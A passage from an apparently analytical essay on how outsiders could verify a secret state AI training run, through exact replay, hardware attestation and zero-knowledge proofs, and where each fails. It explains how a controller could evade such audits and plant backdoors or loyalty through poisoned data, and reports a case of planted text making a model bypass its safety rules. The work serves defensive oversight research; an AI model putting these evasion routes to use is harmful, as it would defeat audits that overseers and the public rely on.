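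### Trusting the software that does the checking

All the auditors of Open-1B rely on RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues call "proprietary" even though they published the training code. If RepOps contained hidden instructions to change the weights slightly under certain conditions, the original cluster and every auditor's copy would make the same change, and all the hashes would match.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a similar attack in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He had altered a compiler, a program that translates human-readable source code into instructions a computer can run, so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new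 version of itself. He could then delete them from the source code, and the login program would remain compromised with "no trace in source anywhere". He thought that a similar alteration in a chip's built-in instructions would be almost impossible to detect.

Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not entirely write themselves. Hardly anyone can write all their own software, so later researchers looked for ways to check code written by others. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, uses a second, independent compiler. In the simplest case, the reviewer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the final program is identical, bit for bit, to the suspect compiler, the suspect compiler matches its source code. To fool this test, an attacker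 would have to plant matching alterations in both compilers.

Wheeler showed that the method works on GCC, a large, widely used compiler, with Intel's compiler as the second compiler. The results differed at first. After a long search, he found that GCC's build process was reusing some old files instead of translating them again, and once he fixed this, the results were identical. This suggests that an innocent mismatch in something as complex as a training run could take a long time to explain. He also points out that his method shows only that a program matches its source code, which may itself be malicious, so someone still has to read it.

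Reproducible builds apply the same idea to ordinary software by letting outsiders rebuild it and compare hashes. According to *Reproducible Builds* (2021), users should reject a vendor's version if it differs from the one that several independent parties have built. In May 2026 Debian, a major version of Linux, began to block new packages that nobody could reproduce (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). In a follow-up message, Gevers allowed developers to request exceptions.

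Volunteers or institutions have to do the rebuilding. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) argues that reproducible software brings users no benefit without independent verifiers, and finds that very few exist. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) describes one such verifier. It adds that the software running the verifiers should be reproducible too, and that this is still an open problem. A secret government model will probably have even fewer verifiers than widely used public software.

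The best way to address Thompson's concern for a training run would be to have different people write a second library from a public description of the exact order of operations. An auditor who got the same hashes with both libraries would have good evidence that neither contained a hidden change. RepOps already runs on several kinds of chips, which makes tampering by one chip maker easier to notice, but one company wrote all these versions. Arun and colleagues mention RepDL, an open-source library from Microsoft that also fixes the order of operations. But two libraries that fix different orders will still produce different bits, so a government would have to publish the order it used.

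### Settling a disagreement between two replays

If an outside laboratory replayed part of the fictional program's run and got a different hash, the program's staff might insist that the laboratory had made a mistake. It would be impractical for a court to repeat the training itself, but the method in *Verde* would let the court find out who was wrong by checking one small calculation.

Both parties would give the court the hashes of their checkpoints. If the hashes match up to checkpoint 411 and differ at 412, both parties repeat the 100 steps in between and hash the result of each. The court finds the first step where the hashes differ, then compares hashes of the individual operations within that step. Its expert recalculates only the first operation where the hashes differ. According to Arun and colleagues, this takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. If the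 program's record were false, its staff could not produce an unbroken series of correct operations that led to the recorded hash.

The method guarantees the right answer if at least one party is honest, but the court may accept a false result if both are dishonest. The method also depends on bitwise reproducibility, because otherwise two honest parties could disagree at the first addition.

### Imitating the original chip

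An auditor can also get matching bits without fixing the order of operations. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed in 2024 that the trainer calculate each operation with extra digits, round the result and record which way it rounded in close cases, so that an auditor can round the same way. Arun and colleagues report that this made training only 1.2 to 1.4 times slower, but produced 18 megabytes of rounding records per step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. If the records grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the fictional program would need 1.2 petabytes for them, a tenth of the space its checkpoints take. Arun and colleagues also object that rounding errors do not always stay within the extra digits.

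Hawkeye reproduces the arithmetic of NVIDIA's matrix circuits on an ordinary processor, without changing the original calculation. Badash and colleagues worked out how the circuits add and round by giving them carefully chosen numbers and examining the results. One generation of chips adds the running total to the first eight products and then adds the next eight, while the following generation adds all sixteen at once. Both cut off excess digits instead of rounding to the nearest value. The software's results matched those of the real chips exactly in 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices.

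This approach would suit a government that refuses to slow its training, because the program would only have to record which GPUs it used and the exact software they ran. However, it covers only matrix multiplication, and Badash and colleagues have not yet built it into a complete model. It is also very slow, taking between 41 and 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. At that speed, one processor would need more than 700 years for a single training step in the fictional program, if each step used about 11 million tokens and every token involved all the parameters. Imitation may be more useful to a court checking a single disputed multiplication.

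### Exact replay in the fictional program

The controller would have to choose exact reproducibility before training began, because it can't be added afterward. If it required five times the usual chip time, the fictional program would need 500 days instead of 100, or five times as many chips. A government that believed it was competing with a rival state would probably refuse. The extra chip time is also uncertain for the fictional model, which has about 620 times as many parameters as Open-1B. The model would not fit on one machine, so the software would have to fix the order of many more exchanges between machines.

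Hardly anyone could audit the fictional program's model at home, because a checkpoint with its optimizer state takes up 12 terabytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes for Open-1B. The Open-1B plan also relies on publishing the training data so that anyone can help. If the data is classified, only people with security clearances can replay the steps. Ten cleared auditors, each with a hundredth of the program's computing power, would need almost 14 years to replay the whole run. They could check the last 1,000 steps in about 50 days, but would have to sample the rest. They would notice even a single altered document in the intervals they replayed.

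A compromise that would take less compute is to use standard software for pretraining and reproducible software only for fine-tuning. A 300-step fine-tuning stage would take 36 hours instead of about 7, which is a small delay. This would be particularly useful for a government that starts from a contractor's finished model, because exact replay could then cover all the training the government did itself.

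Exact reproducibility would also help if the controller stopped the record-keeping at step 60,000 and the staff later supplied data for the rest. The reviewer could rerun the 40,000 missing steps from the last recorded checkpoint, and an exact match with the finished model would confirm the staff's account. Without intermediate checkpoints, she could not divide the work among several groups of machines, so the rerun would take 200 days on the program's original computers. The test would work only if the staff kept using the reproducible software after the record-keeping stopped. Standard software is about five times as fast, so an emergency would give the controller a plausible reason to switch.

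## Hardware attestation when the state owns the machines

A hardware attestation is a statement, signed by a key inside a chip, about which software ran on that chip and in what state. The chip produces it during training, and a computer can check it in a fraction of a second, whereas replay tests a record after the run and takes a great deal of computing. But to rely on an attestation, the reviewer has to trust the chip, the company that made it and everyone who has had physical access to it since.

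### From the factory to the signed report

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's system, explains that the company fuses a secret key into each GPU at the factory and issues a certificate that identifies the chip as genuine. This key belongs to the root of trust, the part of a machine that a verifier has to trust because nothing beneath it can check it.

When the GPU starts, it measures its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, by calculating a hash. It combines this hash with its fused secret to produce a second key, the attestation key, so altered firmware would produce a different key. As *EnclaveX* (2026) describes, the fused key then signs the public half of the attestation key. A verifier can follow the signatures from the attestation key to the chip and from the chip to NVIDIA.

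The training program also needs protection from the people who run the computer. A trusted execution environment is a region of a machine that the operating system cannot read or change. The processor encrypts this region's memory with keys that never leave the chip. Current versions from Intel and AMD can protect a whole virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer.

To check such a machine, the verifier sends it a fresh random number. The chip returns a report containing that number and the hashes of the software the machine loaded, signed with the attestation key. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old report. The verifier follows the signatures back to the manufacturer and compares each hash with its expected value.

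The manufacturer supplies the expected values for its own firmware, but the reviewer should build the training program from source code and calculate its hash herself. Many verifiers leave part of this work to the manufacturers. For example, Intel offers a service that checks the processor's report and forwards the GPU's evidence to a similar service at NVIDIA.

A reviewer who arrives years after a training run is too late to send the chips a random number and get back a signed report from the run. The outside witnesses who countersign the program's log would have to request those reports during the run and have them logged the same night. They should also keep the certificates and expected values, because the manufacturers' services may have closed by the time of the review. Logging also guards against backdating. Someone who extracts a chip's key in 2035 can use it to sign a report dated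 2026, but can't insert that report into a log that witnesses countersigned in 2026.

### From one chip to a cluster

Training the fictional model in 100 days would take about 2,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs running at 40 percent of peak speed, or 250 machines with eight GPUs each. Attestation has only recently begun to suit systems with many GPUs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still described it as better suited to single-GPU tasks than to large training runs, because the protected mode did not support several GPUs working together.

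*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) describes Blackwell systems that encrypt both the link between the processor and the GPUs and the links among the GPUs. The verifier receives one report from the processor and another from the GPU, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after the checks succeed. One earlier NVIDIA mode for several GPUs leaves the traffic between them unencrypted, according to *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum.

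This protection does not cover the network between machines or the storage that holds the dataset and checkpoints, so the training software has to encrypt whatever it sends there and check what it gets back. It must also require a valid report from every other machine before accepting its gradients. Without this check, one of the 250 machines could run unmeasured software and send false gradients, and the others would add them to the total.

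The encryption itself slows the work only slightly in some uses. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that when models are answering requests, the slowdown is less than 7 percent for one with 8 billion parameters and almost zero for one with 70 billion. Training moves far more data between chips, so the slowdown there could be larger.

### An attested program that writes the log

The most direct use of attestation is to have a protected program write the log entries. The program would read the data, hash each batch, run the training step and hash the resulting weights. It would sign the entry with a key that exists only inside the protected environment, and the chip's report would tie that key to the hash of the program. Staff could still choose the data, but they could not train on one dataset and log another.

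Cesarano and Monperrus object that a hash does not show which procedure produced a checkpoint. Having the same program do the training and sign the entry inside a protected environment would partly answer this objection. The protected environment could also strengthen *Training Witnesses*, which relies on a scrambled signing program staying secret, by hiding the program's key with hardware instead.

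*Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls such signed entries workload certificates and notes that developers have released a limited version as open-source software. A certificate could also link an answer to the model and question that produced it, which would help a reviewer determine which model officials were using.

Individual certificates do not show that the set is complete, because staff could run a job without requesting a certificate, or delete the certificate afterwards. The proposed remedy uses secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. If the approved software makes a certificate for every job and numbers them in order, a missing certificate leaves a visible gap. The manufacturer usually approves this software, but the report suggests that this power may be transferable to the verifier. The transfer would be essential in a state program,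 because otherwise the controller would need only the manufacturer's cooperation to install software that made no certificates for certain jobs.

### Fingerprints of the weights on a chip

Shavit proposes a more modest method that does not change the training program. At random moments, a chip's firmware briefly freezes the chip, hashes the weights in its memory and saves the hash. If the operator knew the timing, they could load harmless weights just beforehand. In a large run, each hash covers only the part of the model held on that chip.

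The firmware can keep the hash in storage on the chip that no other software can write to. Or the chip can sign the hash, send it to a server that the inspectors trust, and wait for an acknowledgement before it resumes work. The operator stores the weights themselves. Later, an inspector picks a hash, asks the operator for the matching weights and a training transcript that leads to them, and tests the transcript by replaying it.

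Staff could hand over checkpoints from a different model, whereas a weight fingerprint logged by the firmware is evidence of what was on a particular chip. The firmware could also log the commitment to the training data that Shavit proposes. The operator would have to make this commitment in advance, without knowing which weights the chips would later record.

Shavit's example calculation assumes that each chip saves a fingerprint once every ten days on average. At that rate, each of the fictional program's 2,000 GPUs would save about ten during the main run. The secret fine-tuning after step 100,000 lasts about 0.3 days, so it would leave about 60 fingerprints across the cluster. If the reviewer had to collect them by inspecting chips, her chance of finding at least one after inspecting s chips would be

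1 − e^(−0.1 × 0.3 × s)

Inspecting 100 chips would give her a 95 percent chance. The fingerprint would match nothing in a transcript that ended at step 100,000.

Shavit thinks the same method could work on chips that run a finished model. A fingerprint taken at a random moment would cover the weights in active use, unlike the hash of a file on a server's disk.

Nobody has yet shown how to do all of this reliably. Different training programs keep their weights in different regions of memory, and the firmware has to find the right region, perhaps despite attempts to disguise it. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and Shavit expects that some would have to be exempt. A controller would want to use the exempt chips for the secret fine-tuning.

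### Spot checks from a protected processor

Many data centers have processors that support attestation but GPUs that do not. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two to verify differentially private training, which limits each person's influence on a model and adds noise so that the model reveals little about anyone. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company might falsely claim to have added it.

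In this design, the ordinary GPU does the heavy work of calculating gradients. The protected processor holds the official copy of the weights and the optimizer state, adds the noise and makes each update. As in *Training Witnesses*, the GPU has to submit its result before the processor decides at random whether to check that step. The processor checks a step by recalculating the gradient from the same documents. Training continues in the meantime, but the processor issues a certificate only if every check succeeds.

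Rounding makes honest results differ slightly, as it does in replay, so the check has to allow small differences. A trainer could exploit this tolerance by altering the results slightly at every step. The processor therefore adds up the differences and stops the run if the total exceeds a fixed limit. If one difference is unusually large, it repeats the calculation with more digits before deciding.

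With one step in ten checked, this slowed the training of small language models by 4.4 to 14.9 percent. Doing all the work inside the protected processor would have taken 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as ordinary GPU training. If a trainer forged 50 steps outright, the checks would catch at least one with a probability of 99.5 percent:

1 − 0.9^50 = 0.995

The experiments used one GPU and models with at most about 350 million parameters. The processor was eight or nine times slower than the GPU, so recalculating a tenth of the steps took most of the processor's time. A program with 2,000 GPUs might therefore need nearly as many protected machines, each with 64 processor cores, as in the experiments.

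The design also tolerates rare cheating, which is a serious weakness for a state model. Ge and colleagues tested three ways of forging 50 steps to make a model more accurate. The forgeries raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on every task but one, where the gain was about 2.3 points, so a company would have little reason to take the risk. But a controller who wants to plant a backdoor does not care about average accuracy and could put all the poisoned documents in a single step, which these checks would catch only 10 percent of the time.

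Ge and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with privacy. They calculate that, in the worst case, a few forged steps aimed repeatedly at one person could weaken that person's privacy protection by a factor of hundreds. They set this case aside because such an attack would not improve the model overall. But a controller with a narrow political aim is more like that attacker than like a company that wants better test scores.

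### When the operator is the suspect

Attestation products serve customers who rent computers from a cloud company and do not want its administrators or software to see their data. These customers still rely on the company to guard the building. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, chip makers gave up resistance to physical attacks for speed, so the products depend on an arrangement between the chip maker and the cloud operator.

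In a state program, the operator is the party under suspicion. It has the machines for years and can practice attacks on spare ones. A failed attempt on a chip in its own building might not alert anyone. Extracting one attestation key may be enough to sign false reports, on any computer, that appear to come from that chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

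SecurityWeek reported that in 2025 researchers with physical access to the machines broke the protections of current Intel and AMD processors and also defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on those processors. AMD replied in its October 2025 security bulletin that physical attacks were outside the product's scope and that it planned no mitigations. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel likewise maintained that such attacks were out of scope. These replies are reasonable for products designed for guarded buildings, but they mean that the manufacturers do not claim to protect against a controller who owns the building.

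The companies do sometimes respond to physical attacks. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different flaw that also requires physical access. AMD considered the flaw out of scope but began releasing firmware updates for it in December 2025. The 2025 attacks on processors are harder to fix. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that a full fix requires changing the hardware, and concluded in September 2026 that waiting for one was not realistic that year.

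As a stopgap, Sakurai proposes that the organization managing a machine sign the chip's unique identifier. Checking this signature in addition to the usual report takes a verifier about 5 milliseconds more. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one meant for cloud companies. All three schemes help a customer confirm that a machine is in a well-guarded data center and not in an attacker's workshop. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organization's own machines. If the controller's department signs the identifiers, the scheme adds no protection against the controller. It would be more useful if a court or another independent institution housed the machines and signed the identifiers.

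### Legal power over the manufacturer

A government may be able to falsify attestation reports without attacking the chip. Sakurai notes that the manufacturer knows either the attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it. A government with legal power over the manufacturer could demand the key or secret, or order the company to certify a key that belongs to no real chip. It could also have the company sign firmware that leaves certain jobs out of the log. The resulting reports would pass every check, and a secrecy order could prevent the company's staff from telling anyone.

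The United States has the most direct power to make Intel, AMD or NVIDIA certify a false key. A smaller country that buys their chips can't easily order an American company to do this. Its citizens might therefore have more reason than Americans to trust attestation of their own government's model, though that government would still have the machines, and the American government might be able to interfere.

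Shavit notes that a chip maker and an operator could collude, and recommends open designs for the root of trust so that outsiders can look for backdoors. Google's OpenTitan project has produced one such design, and several large chip companies, including NVIDIA and AMD, have agreed to use another, called Caliptra. However, an open design does not show that the factory followed it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists comparing finished chips with their designs as an unsolved research problem.

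Physical inspection offers some protection. Shavit argues that most attacks on hardware damage the chip in ways that an inspector could find, especially if the packaging shows signs of opening. An inspector would check the serial number, read the log and examine the mechanism that protects it. Inspection may not catch every attack, and inspectors would need access to a secret facility. The controller could also throw away a damaged chip and claim that it had failed, unless someone outside the program kept an inventory.

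Another approach is to attach separate security devices to unmodified AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a secure processor that copies parts of a chip's memory and compares them with the declared work, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The paper estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. A legislature could buy such devices from a supplier it chooses, which would reduce the controller's influence over the manufacturer.

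Replacing the AI chips would be far more expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Replacement may become necessary if a flaw lies in the hardware, and such flaws are common enough to plan for. The same report cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's protected computing and root-of-trust technologies. The signature method may also be fixed in the hardware, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, so chips can't always switch to a new one when the old one becomes unsafe.

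### Harmless programs and other machines

Even a genuine report from an untouched chip identifies only the software that the machine loaded at launch. If someone later exploits a flaw to take control of that software, the hashes in the report stay the same. A reviewer can look for such flaws only if she has the source code and enough time to read it.

The measured program may also work as intended and still produce a harmful model. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main route for hidden behavior, and they describe a case from 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that later became training data for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The text gave users a way around the model's safety rules. An attested training program would have processed that text correctly and signed an accurate record. It would do the same with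 the documents chosen by the fictional controller, each of which looks harmless by itself.

A report from one machine also doesn't show what other machines did. The controller could copy the final checkpoint to a cluster without attestation, fine-tune it there and bring it back. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats undeclared clusters as a gap that workload certificates can't close. It considers chips that stop working without regular permission, but whoever grants the permission could also shut down the program, and a state is unlikely to give an outsider that power. Shavit instead proposes a register of every advanced chip from the factory onwards, which is feasible partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make them in 2023.

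If the government's own servers are attested, a model altered on an undeclared cluster is easier to notice when it is moved back to them, because its weights will not match any in the training record. To avoid detection, the controller would have to keep the altered model on unattested servers as well. A rule that officials may use only attested servers would make this harder to hide from them, because their computers could be set to reject any server without a valid attestation report.

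When the controller orders the record-keeping to stop at step 60,000, the staff can restart the machines with software that makes no entries. The chips would then produce either no reports or reports with different hashes, and the witnesses would notice the next day. But if the controller had already obtained a signing key, the reports could continue as though nothing had changed. A reviewer who can't rule this out needs evidence that doesn't depend on a secret inside a chip, such as a replay on her own machines or a mathematical proof of the computation.

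## Zero-knowledge proofs for training runs that must stay secret

A reviewer can't replay a training run unless she is allowed to read its data. If only people with security clearances may read it, everyone else has to take their word for the result. With a zero-knowledge proof, the reviewer could check the run without seeing its data, code or weights. The program would publish commitments to all of these, along with a short file that anyone could check to confirm that the data, code and starting weights produce the finished weights. Hardware attestation offers a similar assurance with much less computation, but it requires the reviewer to trust a chip.

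*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties such a proof needs. Completeness means an honest trainer with a true claim can always pass the check. Soundness means a trainer with a false claim has only a negligible chance of passing. Zero knowledge means the reviewer learns nothing except that the claim is true. Succinctness means the proof's length and checking time grow more slowly than the computation, so the reviewer doesn't need her own data center.

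Soundness is especially valuable against a state because a sound proof, unlike proof-of-learning, protects against even a forger with an enormous budget, as long as nobody can break the cryptography.

### From one training step to a whole run

Suppose a model has a single weight, w = 2, and predicts a number y by multiplying another number, x, by w. The training example is x = 3 and y = 5, and η, which sets the size of each change, is 0.1. If the error is half the squared difference between prediction and answer, one training step consists of four equations:

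prediction: p = w · x = 6

difference: d = p − y = 1

slope: g = d · x = 3

new weight: w′ = w − η · g = 1.7

The trainer commits to all these numbers, including the intermediate results. It then proves that the numbers satisfy the equations and that x and y are the example the committed dataset lists for this step. If it had secretly trained on y = 4, the new weight would have been 1.4, which does not satisfy the equations with y = 5.

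A real step involves trillions of such operations, mostly in multiplying large tables of numbers, so the reviewer's software has to check many at once. It can test whether table C is the product of tables A and B by picking a random column of numbers, r, and comparing A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For tables with 16,384 rows and columns, this takes about one five-thousandth of the work of multiplying them again. Proof systems use more elaborate versions of the test, in which the trainer answers random challenges about committed tables and masks its answers so that they reveal nothing. For functions that are hard to write as simple arithmetic, the trainer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

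The proofs for successive steps must also form a chain. Each proof links the hash of the weights before a step to the hash of the weights after it, and the next proof must start from that second hash. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes how a system called Kaizen combines the proofs for many steps into one short proof. If the hash of the model in use matched the last hash in the chain, the reviewer would know that the declared data and code produced that model, with no undeclared stage in between or afterwards.

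### Proofs of every step

Garg, Goel and colleagues formally defined such proofs in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023) and built one for logistic regression, a simple statistical method. They noted that general-purpose proof systems could in theory handle any model but would take far too long. *zkDL* (2023) extended the idea to neural networks with several layers. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues introduced Kaizen in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024).

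Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) then turned to language models in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, proving every step of a fine-tuning run that changed only small adapters and left the base model unchanged. Producing 10,000 step proofs one after another would take almost two days, but combining them into one certificate took less than nine minutes. A laptop could check the final proof in about 0.2 seconds. When they deliberately changed the learning rate mid-run, the proof failed. However, the method approximates some functions and accepts results within a small tolerance, which might give a controller a little room to steer the weights.

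*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports measurements of VeriLoRA, another system for adapters, which proves one step at a time. All the systems in the table are working software, but their developers used different hardware and security levels, so the times show progress only roughly.

| Source | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, about 1,000 parameters | 10 minutes in total, after an hour of preparation |
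| *zkDL* | 8-layer network, 10 million parameters | Under 1 second per step |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Image network, 10 million parameters | About 15 minutes per step |
| Akgül and colleagues | Adapters for a language model of unreported size | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| Xia and colleagues | Adapters for a 7-billion-parameter language model | 253 seconds per step |

The last figure is about 11,100 times the length of the training step. At that ratio, proving the fictional program's 100-day run would take its machines about 3,000 years, and proving a 300-step fine-tuning stage would take about nine years. The true times could be longer, because the program updates all of its model's weights, not just an adapter.

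The proofs take so much computation partly because AI chips are designed for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems calculate with numbers about 256 bits long. The trainer also has to account for every intermediate result. One VeriLoRA step for the 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

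Faster software or chips may help less than their makers suggest. Xia and colleagues found that the slowest part of a proof varied with the proof system and the length of the text, so speeding up one part often makes another the bottleneck. Their four changes to zkLLM, a system that proves a model's answers, reduced the total time only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. They also found that someone could change the model's weights in this version of the software and still pass the check, because the code did not tie the weights to the claim. A reviewer of a state model would therefore need experts to examine the proof software, even if the mathematics behind it is sound.

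A program could instead commit to its calculations during training and prove selected ones later, as Xia and colleagues suggest. Only someone who holds the secret files can produce a proof, and the program's controller may refuse. This approach would also suit a state program because a later government that inherited the files could prove what had happened without declassifying them.

### Proving a sample of steps

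*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a system of this kind for the largest models. The researchers have designed the system but not built it.

Earlier systems convert a model's numbers to whole numbers so that they can use a quick test for matrix multiplication. The test checks whether C = AB by comparing A(Br) with Cr for a random vector r, and rounding can make the two differ even when C is correct. Because of the conversion, those systems prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs performed. The new design checks the GPUs' actual rounded arithmetic by recalculating a random sample of the entries in each matrix.

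The trainer first commits to the data, the starting weights and a specification of the training procedure. During training, its software also commits to six sets of intermediate results per layer at every step. A device that the auditor owns hashes the traffic between machines, since the trainer could otherwise invent commitments for a run that never took place. The auditor later names a step, and the trainer reruns it and proves that the results match both its own commitments and the device's hashes. In a state program, somebody outside the controller's reach would have to own the device. Even then, the device couldn't observe traffic inside a single machine.

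Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated what proofs would cost for a model with 405 billion parameters, trained in 100,000 steps for $100 million. Proving one full step would take about 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. Proving every step would cost $1.4 billion, so they suggest 10 proofs of full steps, 600 of one or several layers, and 10,000 of single operations. These would cost about $326,000, or a third of one percent of the training budget. The preparations would add another 2 to 10 percent, mainly to make the GPUs repeat their calculations exactly. This overhead is much smaller than Open-1B's slowdown because the trainer would only have to repeat steps on its own type of hardware.

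The sample would be too small to catch a careful controller. If all the poisoned documents were in one step, the 10 full-step proofs would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it, and the smaller proofs might check the wrong part of that step. Within a chosen step, the system would check 4,605 entries of each large table. This would almost certainly reveal a change to 1 percent of the entries, but would have less than a 0.5 percent chance of finding a change to one entry in a million. It is still unknown how small a harmful change could be.

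The proposal lists 13 unsolved problems and estimates that a usable prototype would take about 36 months. The riskiest problem is that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation for a full language model in the GPUs' own arithmetic. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning. Hardware also makes between 100 and 1,000 silent errors in a run of this size, so an honest program might sometimes fail a challenge.

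### Proving a score

Liang and colleagues' system, published in October 2026, is faster because it proves only the finished model's test score, not how the model was trained. The auditor chooses the test texts after the trainer commits to a finished checkpoint, so the trainer can't adapt the model to them. The trainer then proves the committed model's score without revealing its weights.

For a text of 512 tokens, the reported proving times are 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times are sums of measurements of separate operations on artificial numbers, not timings of a complete proof for a real model.

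A reviewer could use such proofs to look for political bias in a secret model. One suggested score is the difference between a model's errors on two sets of texts. She might choose passages that praise the controller and matching ones that praise a rival, then have the program prove how much more readily the model predicts the first set. She would still have to think of the right test, and a test for a backdoor would have to include the trigger. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

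Similar proofs can show that a committed model produced a particular answer, which would prevent a controller from attributing another model's output to the recorded model. These proofs may become practical much sooner than proofs of training. Xia and colleagues cite a report by the company Attestable of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100 GPU.

### Human ratings and other outside answers

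A proof system can check arithmetic, but no formula determines which of two answers a human rater will prefer. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge method works for all computations that depend on outside answers, such as human judgments, laboratory tests or web pages, even if the reviewer's check can take much longer than the computation did.

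In one example, a company claims to have a secret molecule that passes certain laboratory tests. A dishonest company could pick a molecule at random and make up the results. To catch it, a prospective partner would have to ask the laboratory about that molecule. But a partner who can do this would also learn an honest company's molecule, so the check can't be both reliable and secret. The theorem assumes that the outside answers are random, so it doesn't rule out special methods for particular cases.

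The outside source can solve this problem by signing each question together with its answer, which lets the company prove that it holds validly signed results without revealing them. Chiesa and colleagues showed that this works for every such computation, under a standard assumption about hash functions.

A program that trains on human feedback should therefore have its raters sign each rating when they give it, along with the question and the answers they compared. It could later prove, without revealing any ratings, that it had trained only on signed ones. If it also numbered each rater's ratings and logged the totals, it could prove that it had left none out. Signatures added years later would be much weaker evidence, because the raters might no longer remember what they chose. For reinforcement learning with an automatic scoring rule, such as whether code passes its tests, a proof could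 include the rule, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with this kind of training.

The signer sees the questions and has to be trustworthy. If the controller chose the raters, told them to prefer flattering answers or kept their keys, the proof would still succeed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* makes a similar point about data from the web, where a system can verify which site the data came from but not whether the site was right.

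### What hidden data could still teach

Even if the fictional program could prove all 100,000 steps, the proof would not expose a controller who chose documents that look harmless separately but together make the model loyal. The proof's claim would still be true, because the committed data did produce the weights. Replay has the same limit, but a reviewer who replays the training can read the documents, which a zero-knowledge proof would hide from her, and may notice a pattern.

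Keeping the code secret makes this problem worse. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, the auditor receives only a hash of the training specification. If a secret specification used an error formula that rewarded praise for the controller, the proof would still confirm that the program had applied the formula correctly. A state program could publish the formula without revealing any of its data.

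The reviewer learns more if the program also proves a stated property of the data. Akgül and colleagues proved that training stayed within a quota for each category of document, for example that no more than 5 percent of the items were medical. But the categories came from labels attached beforehand, and a controller could label propaganda as general text.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose running a public classifier, a program that sorts documents, inside the proof. The classifier would examine a random sample, and the proof would show that the share of flagged documents was below a limit. This check no longer depends on the trainer's labels, but a sample can easily miss a small number of documents. If the classifier examined a million of the fictional program's documents and flagged none, the reviewer could be 99 percent sure only that it would flag fewer than about 5,000 in the whole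 set. That is 20 times the 250 that might be enough for a backdoor. Because the classifier is public, the controller could also run it on each document in advance and keep only those that passed.

Combining human inspectors with proofs might work better. A few inspectors with clearances could read the documents, and a proof based on the same dataset commitment could show everyone else that the program had trained on exactly those documents. The inspectors would not have to rerun the training, and the public would have to trust only their judgment of the documents.

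## What a complete and true record shows about hidden behavior

Suppose the reviewer has everything she could ask for. The hashes match, every replay succeeds, no stage is missing, and the servers run the final recorded checkpoint. She would now like to conclude that the model does not secretly serve the controller. Her argument might run as follows:

1. The record lists everything that went into the training.
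2. If any of it was harmful, she can recognize it.
3. A model trained without harmful inputs has no hidden behavior.

A perfect record guarantees only that the list of training inputs is complete and true. If a reviewer finds nothing harmful in that list, she can conclude that the model has no hidden behavior only by assuming that she can recognize harmful inputs and that hidden behavior requires them. Both assumptions are about how models learn, so the record can't confirm them.

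### How little harmful data it takes

A person reading one document a minute, without sleeping, would need about 2,000 years to read the fictional program's 1.07 billion documents. Software therefore has to do most of the reading, and how hard it is to find harmful documents depends partly on how many there are.

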